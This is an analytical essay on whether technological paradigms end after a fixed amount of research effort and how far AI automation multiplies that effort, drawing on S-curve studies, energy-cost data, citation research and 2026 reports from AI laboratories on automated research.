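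## Do paradigms end after a given amount of effort?

The first premise of the argument about automation is that a paradigm ends after a certain amount of research, however long that takes. Evidence that research speeds up progress is not enough to establish this. Research can improve a technology for decades, and the paradigm behind it may still end because a rival overtakes it or its raw materials become scarce.

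### Foster's curve

Richard Foster gave this premise its best-known form in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He argued that engineering effort, not the passage of time, improves a technology, so he drew the S-curve with effort on the horizontal axis. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the flat top of his curve to physical limits, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships or the transmission capability of copper wire. The slides recommend the curve for raising strategic questions but add that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

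Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, explain the S-curve by what engineers know about the technology. At first they understand it poorly and spend much of their effort exploring different paths. Later they learn which improvements yield the most for the effort and concentrate on those. As the technology approaches its limits, each further improvement takes more effort.

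They also warn that an S-curve drawn against years can mislead if effort changes. Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve, reaching 10 per cent of its limit after 10,000 researcher-years, 50 per cent after 20,000 and 90 per cent after 30,000. A thousand researchers would take it from 50 to 90 per cent in ten years. If 900 of them leave when it reaches 50 per cent, the remaining hundred will get it only to about 55 per cent in that time. On a plot against years, the technology will seem to have reached its limit when it is little more than halfway there.

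### Disk drives

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen looked for S-curves in computer disk drives. Recording density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, had grown by a steady 34 per cent a year, doubling about every 2.4 years. Christensen also plotted density against engineering effort, using the industry's revenue as a proxy, and found that it rose at an increasing rate. Density did not level off, as it would at the top of an S-curve, when plotted against either time or effort.

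This seems to conflict with the finding of Bloom and colleagues that each chip researcher contributed less and less to progress, but they measured percentage gains, which could explain the difference. If density grows by 34 per cent a year and revenue by 20 per cent, the density gained per dollar of revenue rises by about 12 per cent a year, while the percentage gain per dollar falls by about 17 per cent.

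Revenue is also a doubtful measure of effort. Firms can change the share of revenue they spend on engineering. Better disks also attract more buyers, so revenue is partly a result of progress. The industry-wide trend covers several generations of components, so, like the cost of steel, it can keep improving while the approaches behind it are replaced.

### Energy costs and government research

Schilling and Esmundo measured effort more directly. They added up what nine governments had spent on research into each energy technology from 1974 to 2005 and compared the totals with American cost estimates for 1980 to 2005. The table shows the midpoint of the upper and lower cost estimates in 2005 dollars. Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to collect the sun's heat, while photovoltaic panels turn light directly into electricity.

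| Technology | Cents per kWh, 1980 | Cents per kWh, 2005 | Fall in cost | kWh per dollar, 1980 | kWh per dollar, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 47.2 | 4.9 | 90% | 2.1 | 20.4 |
| Geothermal | 12.6 | 3.7 | 71% | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Concentrating solar | 76.8 | 13.0 | 83% | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Photovoltaic | 115.7 | 24.9 | 78% | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Measured in kilowatt-hours per dollar, wind and geothermal power improved much more for each dollar of research than either kind of solar power. The researchers concluded that governments had underfunded wind and geothermal. This comparison also depends on the scale used. Geothermal power gained 19 kilowatt-hours per dollar and photovoltaics only 3, but the cost of photovoltaics fell by a larger percentage, though governments had also spent more on them.

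For wind and geothermal power, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve with cumulative spending in place of the year. They had to choose the curve's limit before a regression could estimate its position and steepness, so they tried a range of limits. For wind they used a limit of 50 kilowatt-hours per dollar, or 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and estimated that the technology would reach it once cumulative spending hit $6 billion. By 2005 the nine governments had spent just over $2.6 billion. For geothermal power they used a limit of 276 kilowatt-hours per dollar and estimated that reaching it would take $16 billion, compared with $4.1 billion spent by 2005.

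These totals resemble lifetime efforts, but the data hardly constrain them. The fit improved for wind as the researchers lowered the assumed limit, and for geothermal power as they raised it. It is hard to tell from a technology's record where progress will flatten until the flattening has started. Near-term forecasts depend less on the limit. With a limit of 276, geothermal power would become cheaper than fossil fuels before spending reached $7.5 billion, and with a limit of 100, before it reached $9.8 billion. The published geothermal formula seems to contain an error, because its coefficients imply about 73 kilowatt-hours per dollar at the 2005 level of spending, while the recorded figure was 27.

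Costs since then have not followed these curves. In *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023*, the International Renewable Energy Agency gives worldwide average costs for new plants of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for photovoltaics, 3.3 for onshore wind and 7.1 for geothermal power, or roughly 2.8, 2.1 and 4.6 cents in 2005 dollars. The cost of photovoltaics, which Schilling and Esmundo had placed at the start of a slow curve, fell by a factor of almost nine. Wind came close to its fitted limit. Geothermal power, which had shown no sign of slowing, was no cheaper than in 2005. The comparison is rough because it sets worldwide averages against American estimates, and the solar figure would be higher if every country counted equally, as in the data of Baumgärtner and Farmer. These problems are too small to explain the difference between solar and geothermal power.

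The geothermal forecast depended on research spending, so it could have failed because governments spent too little. The solar result is a clearer failure of the method, though not necessarily of the idea that effort measures how long a paradigm lasts. Solar manufacturers greatly expanded production and did their own research, much of it in China, but a count of spending by nine governments includes none of this.

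A technology can also get worse despite research, as fossil-fuel power did. The average running cost of American fossil-fuel plants fell from 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990 to 1.1 cents in 1999, then rose to 1.8 cents in 2005. The nine governments had spent almost $38 billion on fossil-fuel research since 1974. Schilling and Esmundo explain that these technologies had matured long before, so fuel prices affected costs more than research did. They add that scarce inputs can turn an S-curve downwards. When a paradigm ends then depends partly on how much of the input people have used up.

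### Misjudged limits

In 1979 IBM believed that its ferrite-oxide disk drives had reached their maximum recording density, so it switched to thin-film technology, which had more potential. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving their ferrite-oxide drives. Schilling and Esmundo, citing Christensen, report that the two firms eventually reached eight times the density that IBM had considered the limit.

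IBM was wrong about where ferrite's limit was, but ferrite may still have had a limit, and reaching it may have taken a fixed amount of effort that nobody knew in 1979. The first premise can therefore survive this objection, but forecasting is harder to defend. If the engineers who knew the technology best could fail to foresee three further doublings of density, we should have little confidence in an outsider's estimate of how much effort remains before a paradigm ends.

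Firms can also raise a limit by changing a product's design. Analysts then have to decide whether the redesigned product belongs to the same paradigm, with a larger lifetime effort, or starts a new one. If they decide after seeing the data, they can make almost any history look like a series of paradigms with equal lifetime efforts.

### Engineers who leave early

A belief that a technology is exhausted can make it look exhausted. If Hitachi and Fujitsu had followed IBM, ferrite density would have levelled off at one-eighth of what was possible. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides mention a naphthalene-based chemical process that eventually stopped improving. That alone does not show whether chemists had reached a limit or had moved on to a different raw material.

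Plotting performance against effort should solve this problem, because a technology that nobody works on does not move along the horizontal axis. Concentrating solar power is a partial example. Its cost fell from 76.8 to 18.5 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1980 and 1990, but only to 14.7 cents by 2003. This looks like exhaustion when plotted against years, but the later points lie close together when plotted against cumulative research spending, because governments had greatly reduced their funding. Schilling and Esmundo think the technology may have completed one S-curve and started another.

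The engineers left a paradigm early if each unit of effort still achieved as much as before, but had a good reason to leave if it achieved much less. Testing this requires a separate record of the effort on each paradigm. Total spending by disk-drive makers would not be enough, since it would keep rising as their engineers moved from ferrite to thin film.

### Overtaken while still improving

A new technology often performs worse than the established one at first, and overtakes it because it improves faster or has a higher limit. Suppose the established technology performs four times as well as its rival and improves by 10 per cent a year, while the rival improves by 40 per cent. The rival will overtake it in 5.7 years. Now suppose that doubling the effort on a technology doubles the yearly growth in the logarithm of its performance. If effort doubles on both, the rival takes 2.9 years. If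 it doubles only on the rival, the rival takes 2.4 years. But if it doubles only on the established technology, the rival takes 9.5 years, so the extra effort makes the old paradigm last longer.

The total effort that goes into the old paradigm is no more stable. If a thousand researchers work on it initially, it receives 5,700 researcher-years of work before the rival overtakes it. The total is the same if effort doubles on both technologies. It drops to 2,400 if only the rival gets more effort, and rises to 19,000 if only the established technology does. For displaced paradigms, the first premise therefore holds only if automation increases effort on old and new approaches in about the same proportion. The premise could fail if AI systems are better at refining designs that already have plenty of data than at starting new ones.

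Displacement also makes lifetime effort hard to measure from historical records. If researchers had put 50,000 researcher-years into a technology when a rival replaced it, its lifetime effort was at least 50,000, but nobody knows how much more it could have absorbed. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial alive. They record that each patient survived at least until then and use methods that account for the unknown date of death. Counting every replaced technology as exhausted underestimates lifetime effort, especially in industries with strong rivals.

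### Crowded fields

Extra research may also entrench a paradigm. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They argue that when a field publishes too many papers, readers and reviewers can't consider each new idea on its merits, so they judge it by how it relates to famous work. New ideas also compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread through the whole field.

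The citation data fit these predictions. To measure how settled a field is, the researchers ranked its 50 most-cited papers each year and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order did not change. They also used a disruption score, which is high if later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. The first three columns of figures are their estimates, and the last multiplies the number of papers by the share that are highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5 per cent of scores.

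| Papers per year in the field | Correlation with next year's ranking | Papers with a positive disruption score | Highly disruptive papers | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | – | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column weakens the objection considerably. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive papers, though they make up a much smaller share of its output. This looks like strongly diminishing returns to simultaneous effort, as with a λ well below 1, and doesn't show that extra research is useless or harmful. However, the ranking of famous papers changes less in larger fields, so the additional disruptive papers may have trouble getting noticed.

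In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans check their result with a regression that includes both years and effort. Ten times as many papers raises the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 more years of a field's history. Years and effort are easier to separate here than in most cost data because some fields did not grow steadily. In biochemistry and molecular biology, for example, the correlation between the year and the logarithm of the number of papers was only 0.32. Chu and Evans cannot rule out reverse causation, in which a productive set of central ideas attracts more researchers to a field.

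A stable ranking of papers also doesn't mean that a paradigm has lasted. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, but it describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein. Biologists can keep citing it while their theories change completely, and Chu and Evans accept that the field has hardly been stagnant.

Entrenchment may be weaker in engineering, where it is easier to show that a new approach works. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, finds the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for new tools that a single laboratory can check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning. A disk that holds twice as much data is also easy to test. The objection is stronger for approaches that need years of investment before anyone can measure their performance.

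### Leaders who die

If a new approach has to wait for supporters of the old one to retire or die, extra research will not bring it much sooner. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths had to wait in this way. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

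After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8.6 per cent more, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield. Only three of the 452 leading scientists had served on panels reviewing grant applications in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues therefore doubt that the leaders deliberately kept others out, and think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure.

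This is good evidence that the direction of research depends partly on who is alive. The total number of papers in the subfields rose by only about 5 per cent, which could not be distinguished from zero, so the main change was in who did the research and what they built on. Adding researchers might not have had the same effect if they too had avoided these subfields. Where such a delay matters, it would last about as many years with automated research as without it, unless AI systems or the people directing them were more willing to challenge established scientists.

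But the deaths did not end paradigms. The newcomers worked on mainstream topics within each subfield, and their papers did not radically disrupt earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues also mention several studies that found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a true change of paradigm. They warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. The results may apply even less to industry, where a firm can sell a better product without first convincing the leading experts on the old one.

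### A definition of lifetime effort

To measure lifetime effort, researchers need to agree on when a paradigm starts, when it is exhausted and what to count. They can start from the first year of sustained improvement and count researcher-years of constant quality spent on that paradigm alone. For the end, they could use the point at which the improvement per researcher-year falls below a chosen fraction of its peak and never recovers. Then:

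lifetime effort = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T

S₁ is the research effort in the first year, and S_T is the effort in the last year before the threshold. If λ is below 1, each S should become S^λ, as in the idea-production equation.

The total effort depends on the threshold. In the logistic curve example, improvement per researcher-year falls to a third of its peak after about 30,000 researcher-years and to a tenth after about 36,500. The total also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. With the low β that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, the percentage gain per researcher-year began falling long ago, but the number of transistors gained per researcher-year keeps rising, so chips would never be exhausted on that scale. Because exhaustion requires that improvement never recovers, nobody can be sure of its date until long afterwards.

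The argument about automation requires only that a given paradigm absorb the same total effort over its lifetime whether research on it is fast or slow. The best test would be a paradigm whose funding changed sharply for reasons unrelated to its progress, as funding for energy research did after the oil crisis of 1973–74. If effort determines when the paradigm runs out, the curve of progress against cumulative effort should continue smoothly through the change in funding, while the curve against years should bend.

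Effort can forecast the end of a new paradigm only if different paradigms also absorb similar total effort over their lifetimes. For example, if three paradigms with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 researchers last 40, 20 and 10 years, each absorbs 40,000 researcher-years, and effort is the better guide. If they all last 20 years, they absorb 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 researcher-years, and years are the better guide. A real comparison would need dozens of paradigms, and would have to treat the years and effort of displaced ones as minimums, since they might otherwise have lasted longer. It would also have to account for promising technologies attracting more researchers, because a paradigm with more room for improvement may then have both more effort and a longer life.

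No dataset that researchers have used to compare years with effort meets these requirements. The Performance Curve Database does not record research effort or the dates when one approach replaced another. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort for only a few technologies, mostly at the level of whole industries or crops. Schilling and Esmundo separated spending by technology but left out companies' research spending, and most of the renewable technologies they studied were still improving rapidly when the data ended.

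For science, the data published with Chu and Evans (2021) come closest to allowing a test. They give the number of papers and the stability of the most-cited list for each subject in each year. Anyone could add up the papers and check whether the lists change after a certain number of papers or a certain number of years. But a change in the list would be only a rough sign that a paradigm had ended, and the number of papers can rise without any increase in research.

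## How far automation multiplies research effort

The argument about shorter paradigms also requires AI systems to multiply the research effort that goes into a paradigm each year. Nearly all the direct evidence on this premise comes from companies that develop AI models and use them in their own research. A large multiplier should appear there early, because most of the work happens on computers.

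### Tasks, output, effort and progress

Claims about automated research may refer to the share of tasks that AI does, the output of each researcher, effective research effort, or the rate of progress. A large change in one can accompany a small change in another.

Suppose an AI laboratory hands half of its researchers' work to AI systems that do it almost instantly. The researchers have twice as much time for the other half, so each can prepare twice as many experiments. But the laboratory has no more computers, so many of the experiments have to wait. Its effective research effort might rise by only a third, meaning that it achieves as much as it would without AI but with a third more researchers and a third more computers. If λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 0.5, the technology improves about 15 per cent faster.

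The laboratory could truthfully report that AI does half of the work, that output per researcher has doubled, or that progress is 15 per cent faster. The second premise is about effective research effort, so the figure to use in this example is the effort multiplier, 1.33.

### Why automating 80 per cent of tasks may not be enough

Anthropic says that its Claude models now write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its software. If people did only a fifth of all the work on a research project, the company could do five times as much research, but only under several favourable assumptions.

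In a hypothetical project, ten tasks each take a person ten days, and AI takes over eight of them. If the AI does them instantly and nobody has to check the results, the project takes 20 days of human work instead of 100, so the same staff can complete five times as many projects, a multiplier of 5. If instructing the AI and checking its work take a quarter of the time the eight tasks used to take, the project takes 40 days and the multiplier is 2.5. If the tasks instead vary in length and the eight automated ones took only 40 of the original 100 days, the project still takes at least 60, and the multiplier cannot exceed 1.7.

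Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that the automated tasks used to take, and s is the factor by which automation speeds them up. The multiplier stays below 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes.

Anthropic has already met this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint. Writing code is also only one part of research. Anthropic says in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

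The example's fivefold ceiling holds only if every project needs its ten tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers might instead use large amounts of AI work to compensate for scarce human work, for example by running twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which it assumes to be between 0 (fixed proportions) and 1. At 0.5, if people put all their time into the remaining fifth of the tasks and AI did ten times the original amount of work on each of the others, effort would rise about eightfold. With unlimited AI work, it would rise 25-fold.

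The model also separates two ways better AI can help. Greater efficiency means more AI work from the same computers, which brings the research multiplier closer to its existing ceiling. If AI becomes more capable, the share of tasks that only people can do falls, and the ceiling rises. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, cutting that share from 20 to 10 per cent doubles the ceiling from 5 to 10. By design, the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which could keep the multiplier well below these figures.

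### Labour and compute

AI researchers need computing power, or "compute", to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour and compute in a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is the combined labour of people and AI systems. The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the start. The elasticity σ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, perhaps because careful researchers can learn what they need from a few small experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, perhaps because each good idea eventually needs a large-scale test. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).

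Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, γ is 0.5, and AI raises labour tenfold while compute stays the same.

With σ at 0.5, both exponents in the formula are −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Tenfold labour yields less than twice the effort, and even unlimited labour would only double it. With σ at 2,

F = (0.5 + 0.5·√10)² = 4.3

Effort now rises more than fourfold and has no ceiling.

But compute for experiments may not stay the same, because automated researchers need compute too. If running them took half of the laboratory's experimental compute, effort would still rise 3.7-fold with σ at 2. With σ at 0.5, it would fall by about 5 per cent, despite the tenfold increase in labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding grew 100-fold in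 six months. The paper has almost no data on how large that share is at any company.

### Two estimates of how easily labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, but three of the companies enter later, so they have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The method assumes companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute should greatly increase its compute per employee.

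In the simpler version of the model, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute appear to be close substitutes.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If those models become ten times larger, the same computers can run only a tenth as many such experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

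The two versions disagree because the price relative to wages fell in one and rose in the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were replacing labour. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. If labour could easily replace such experiments, companies should have spent a smaller share of their money on them. They spent a larger share, which suggests that the experiments were hard to replace.

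| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity in the last row, 0.89, is slightly below 1, so labour and compute are complements even in the simpler version. At that elasticity, with equal weights, tenfold labour would raise effort 2.9-fold, and the ceiling on that increase would be more than 300-fold. Whether σ is just above or just below 1 therefore matters little for the multipliers that companies might reach soon.

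The estimate with frontier experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the nearly perfect fit is only weak evidence for the estimate.

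The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error that was the same for every company and year would not affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

The wage and staff figures are also rough, because the staff counts include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies also chose their compute and staff while both were growing very fast, so the cheapest mix on paper may not have been available. The estimates allow a wide range of elasticities, and 0.5 and 2 are both reasonable to consider.

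### Work led by Claude

Anthropic's newest measure is a task-based index, published in September 2026, of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index draws on internal messages and other work records, and grades the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed along with a list of more than sixty research tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without any human involvement.

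By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. These figures are self-reported. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a slightly different starting point of 1 per cent in March.

The index does not give an effort multiplier, but we can estimate one that might be compatible with it. Suppose that its percentages are shares of working time. Suppose also that supervising the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads takes a tenth of the time people once spent doing it, that collaboration makes another 64 per cent 1.5 times as fast, and that the last 10 per cent takes as long as before. The staff would then be 1.8 times as productive, before allowing for any shortage of compute.

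Anthropic's view of its own overall speedup is consistent with a multiplier of that size. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk assessment, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. In July, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also wrote that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

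These statements are also self-reported, and Anthropic has mixed incentives. Reporting a high figure helps advertise its products, but reporting one above the threshold could oblige it to take further precautions. Its doubt that it has doubled its speed is still informative, because AI writes most of its code and leads a quarter of its research.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

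All the figures in the announcement are self-reported. In mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

If an agent did as much in an hour as a researcher, the organisation would have 4.1 times the labour of its staff alone. With fixed compute and equal weights, this would multiply effort by 1.6 if σ is 0.5 and by 2.3 if σ is 2. But running time is a poor measure of labour, because an agent can do in minutes what takes a person a day, or spend hours on an approach a person would have dropped. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents,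 not how many researchers they could replace.

Agents also need help from people. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used another AI system to classify the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the share across all tasks could be different. Little of the agents' output went into high-level planning, and people still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

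The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase. When new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's most advanced class of models that month, researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to other models within a week, which suggests that a shortage of compute had been limiting how many experiments they could run.

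OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical and forecasts that adding agents and compute to a problem will produce more and more repetition and wasted work, which a count of agent hours would not measure.

### What developers say and what they produce

Measurements of individual productivity vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joel Becker and others, which found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Those tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about present systems, but it is still a reason not to assume that developers work faster because they use AI.

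Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey published in May 2026, in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very probably too high.

Such surveys can be small as well as hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, although METR's own research had shown that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also warned that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the whole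 process, so showing that AI cannot yet replace researchers does not rule out a large multiplier.

Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to The Decoder, the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI makes it easy to write long programs, so an engineer who adds eight times as much code has not necessarily solved eight times as many problems.

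None of these studies directly measures how far automation multiplies research effort. A good test would give AI systems to some research teams but not others, give every team the same amount of compute, and compare what they discovered. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related experiment in which companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but they note that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

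### Does the gain feed on itself?

Better AI systems may speed up the research that produces still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure the abilities of AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

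- the return to research, r, which they set at 1 because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them appear to have roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index;
- the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient by a factor of 2.72, which they estimate at 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual gain, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had no clear effect on productivity with the earlier model and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the later one. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

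They stress that the calculation is rough. It combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of Opus 4.8. It also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although labour is only one of the inputs. This simplification and the likely exaggeration in the survey both make the loop look stronger than it is. If effort had only doubled, the gain would be 4.4 per cent per point.

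The conclusion also depends on two uncertain growth rates. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to around 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate but above the 4.4 per cent that a doubling implies. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold because companies now run so many agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

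The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If effort had doubled over the last four points, the latest gain would be 19 per cent per point, enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A constant multiplier would also use up a paradigm's lifetime effort sooner, so the argument about shorter paradigms does not depend on such a loop. It does require an estimate of the multiplier's size.

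### The multiplier in 2026

Estimates of staff productivity must be converted into effective research effort before they can serve as multipliers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If companies choose their inputs well, that share is also labour's weight in the formula. The table uses this weight to convert the gains that staff have reported, assuming compute stays the same.

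| Gain in staff productivity | Effort multiplier if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of the 2026 survey) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2-fold (high end of the 2026 survey) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Some staff may already have allowed for time spent waiting for compute when they estimated their gains, in which case the table corrects for it twice. Anthropic judges that its research is significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, which suggests an upper limit of about 2. The evidence therefore supports an effort multiplier of roughly 1.1 to 2 for the leading AI companies in mid-2026. A multiplier of 4 would be possible only if the staff's highest estimate were accurate and compute imposed no limit.

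This range applies to software research. There is no comparable measurement for paradigms such as solar cells, batteries or disk drives. In those fields, laboratories, test equipment and factories take the place of compute in the formula. Where physical experiments account for most of the cost and AI does not make them cheaper, the multiplier is probably closer to 1.

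## How much shorter paradigms would become

If a paradigm ends after a certain amount of research, we can calculate how much sooner it would end if research effort were multiplied. The simplest way is to divide the paradigm's lifetime by the multiplier, so ten times the effort would shorten a forty-year paradigm to four years. This is correct only if effort would otherwise have stayed constant. Research effort usually grows, so the multiplier usually saves fewer years than this.

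### Converting effort into years

Let S₀ be the yearly research effort when a paradigm begins, g the rate at which effort grows, and T the paradigm's lifetime. After t years the effort is S₀·e^(gt). Adding it up over the whole lifetime gives the lifetime effort:

L = S₀·(e^(gT) − 1)/g

Suppose g is 0.05, or about 5 per cent a year, which is close to historical rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of worldwide research effort at under 5 per cent a year, and Bloom and colleagues put growth in chip research at 6.8 per cent. If the paradigm lasts 40 years, L is about 128 times S₀. A paradigm that starts with a thousand researchers therefore uses about 128,000 researcher-years, compared with 40,000 if their number had never grown.

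Now suppose that automation multiplies effort by k from the start, and that effort still grows at the rate g. Setting the new total equal to L gives the new lifetime:

T′ = (1/g)·log(1 + (e^(gT) − 1)/k)

Tenfold effort shortens the paradigm from 40 years to 9.9, rather than to 4. Without automation, the research staff would have grown to 7.4 times its original size by year 40, and most of the work would have happened in the later years. The automated paradigm ends before the staff has grown much, so average effort over the paradigm's lifetime only quadruples, from 3.2 S₀ to 12.9 S₀.

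For the leading AI companies in mid-2026, the evidence supported a multiplier of roughly 1.1 to 2, which would shorten the 40-year paradigm to between 38 and 29 years.

Automation may also arrive when a paradigm is well under way. After 20 years, the paradigm in the example is halfway through its years but has used only 27 per cent of its lifetime effort. If automation then makes effort ten times as large, the remaining work takes 3.2 years instead of 20.

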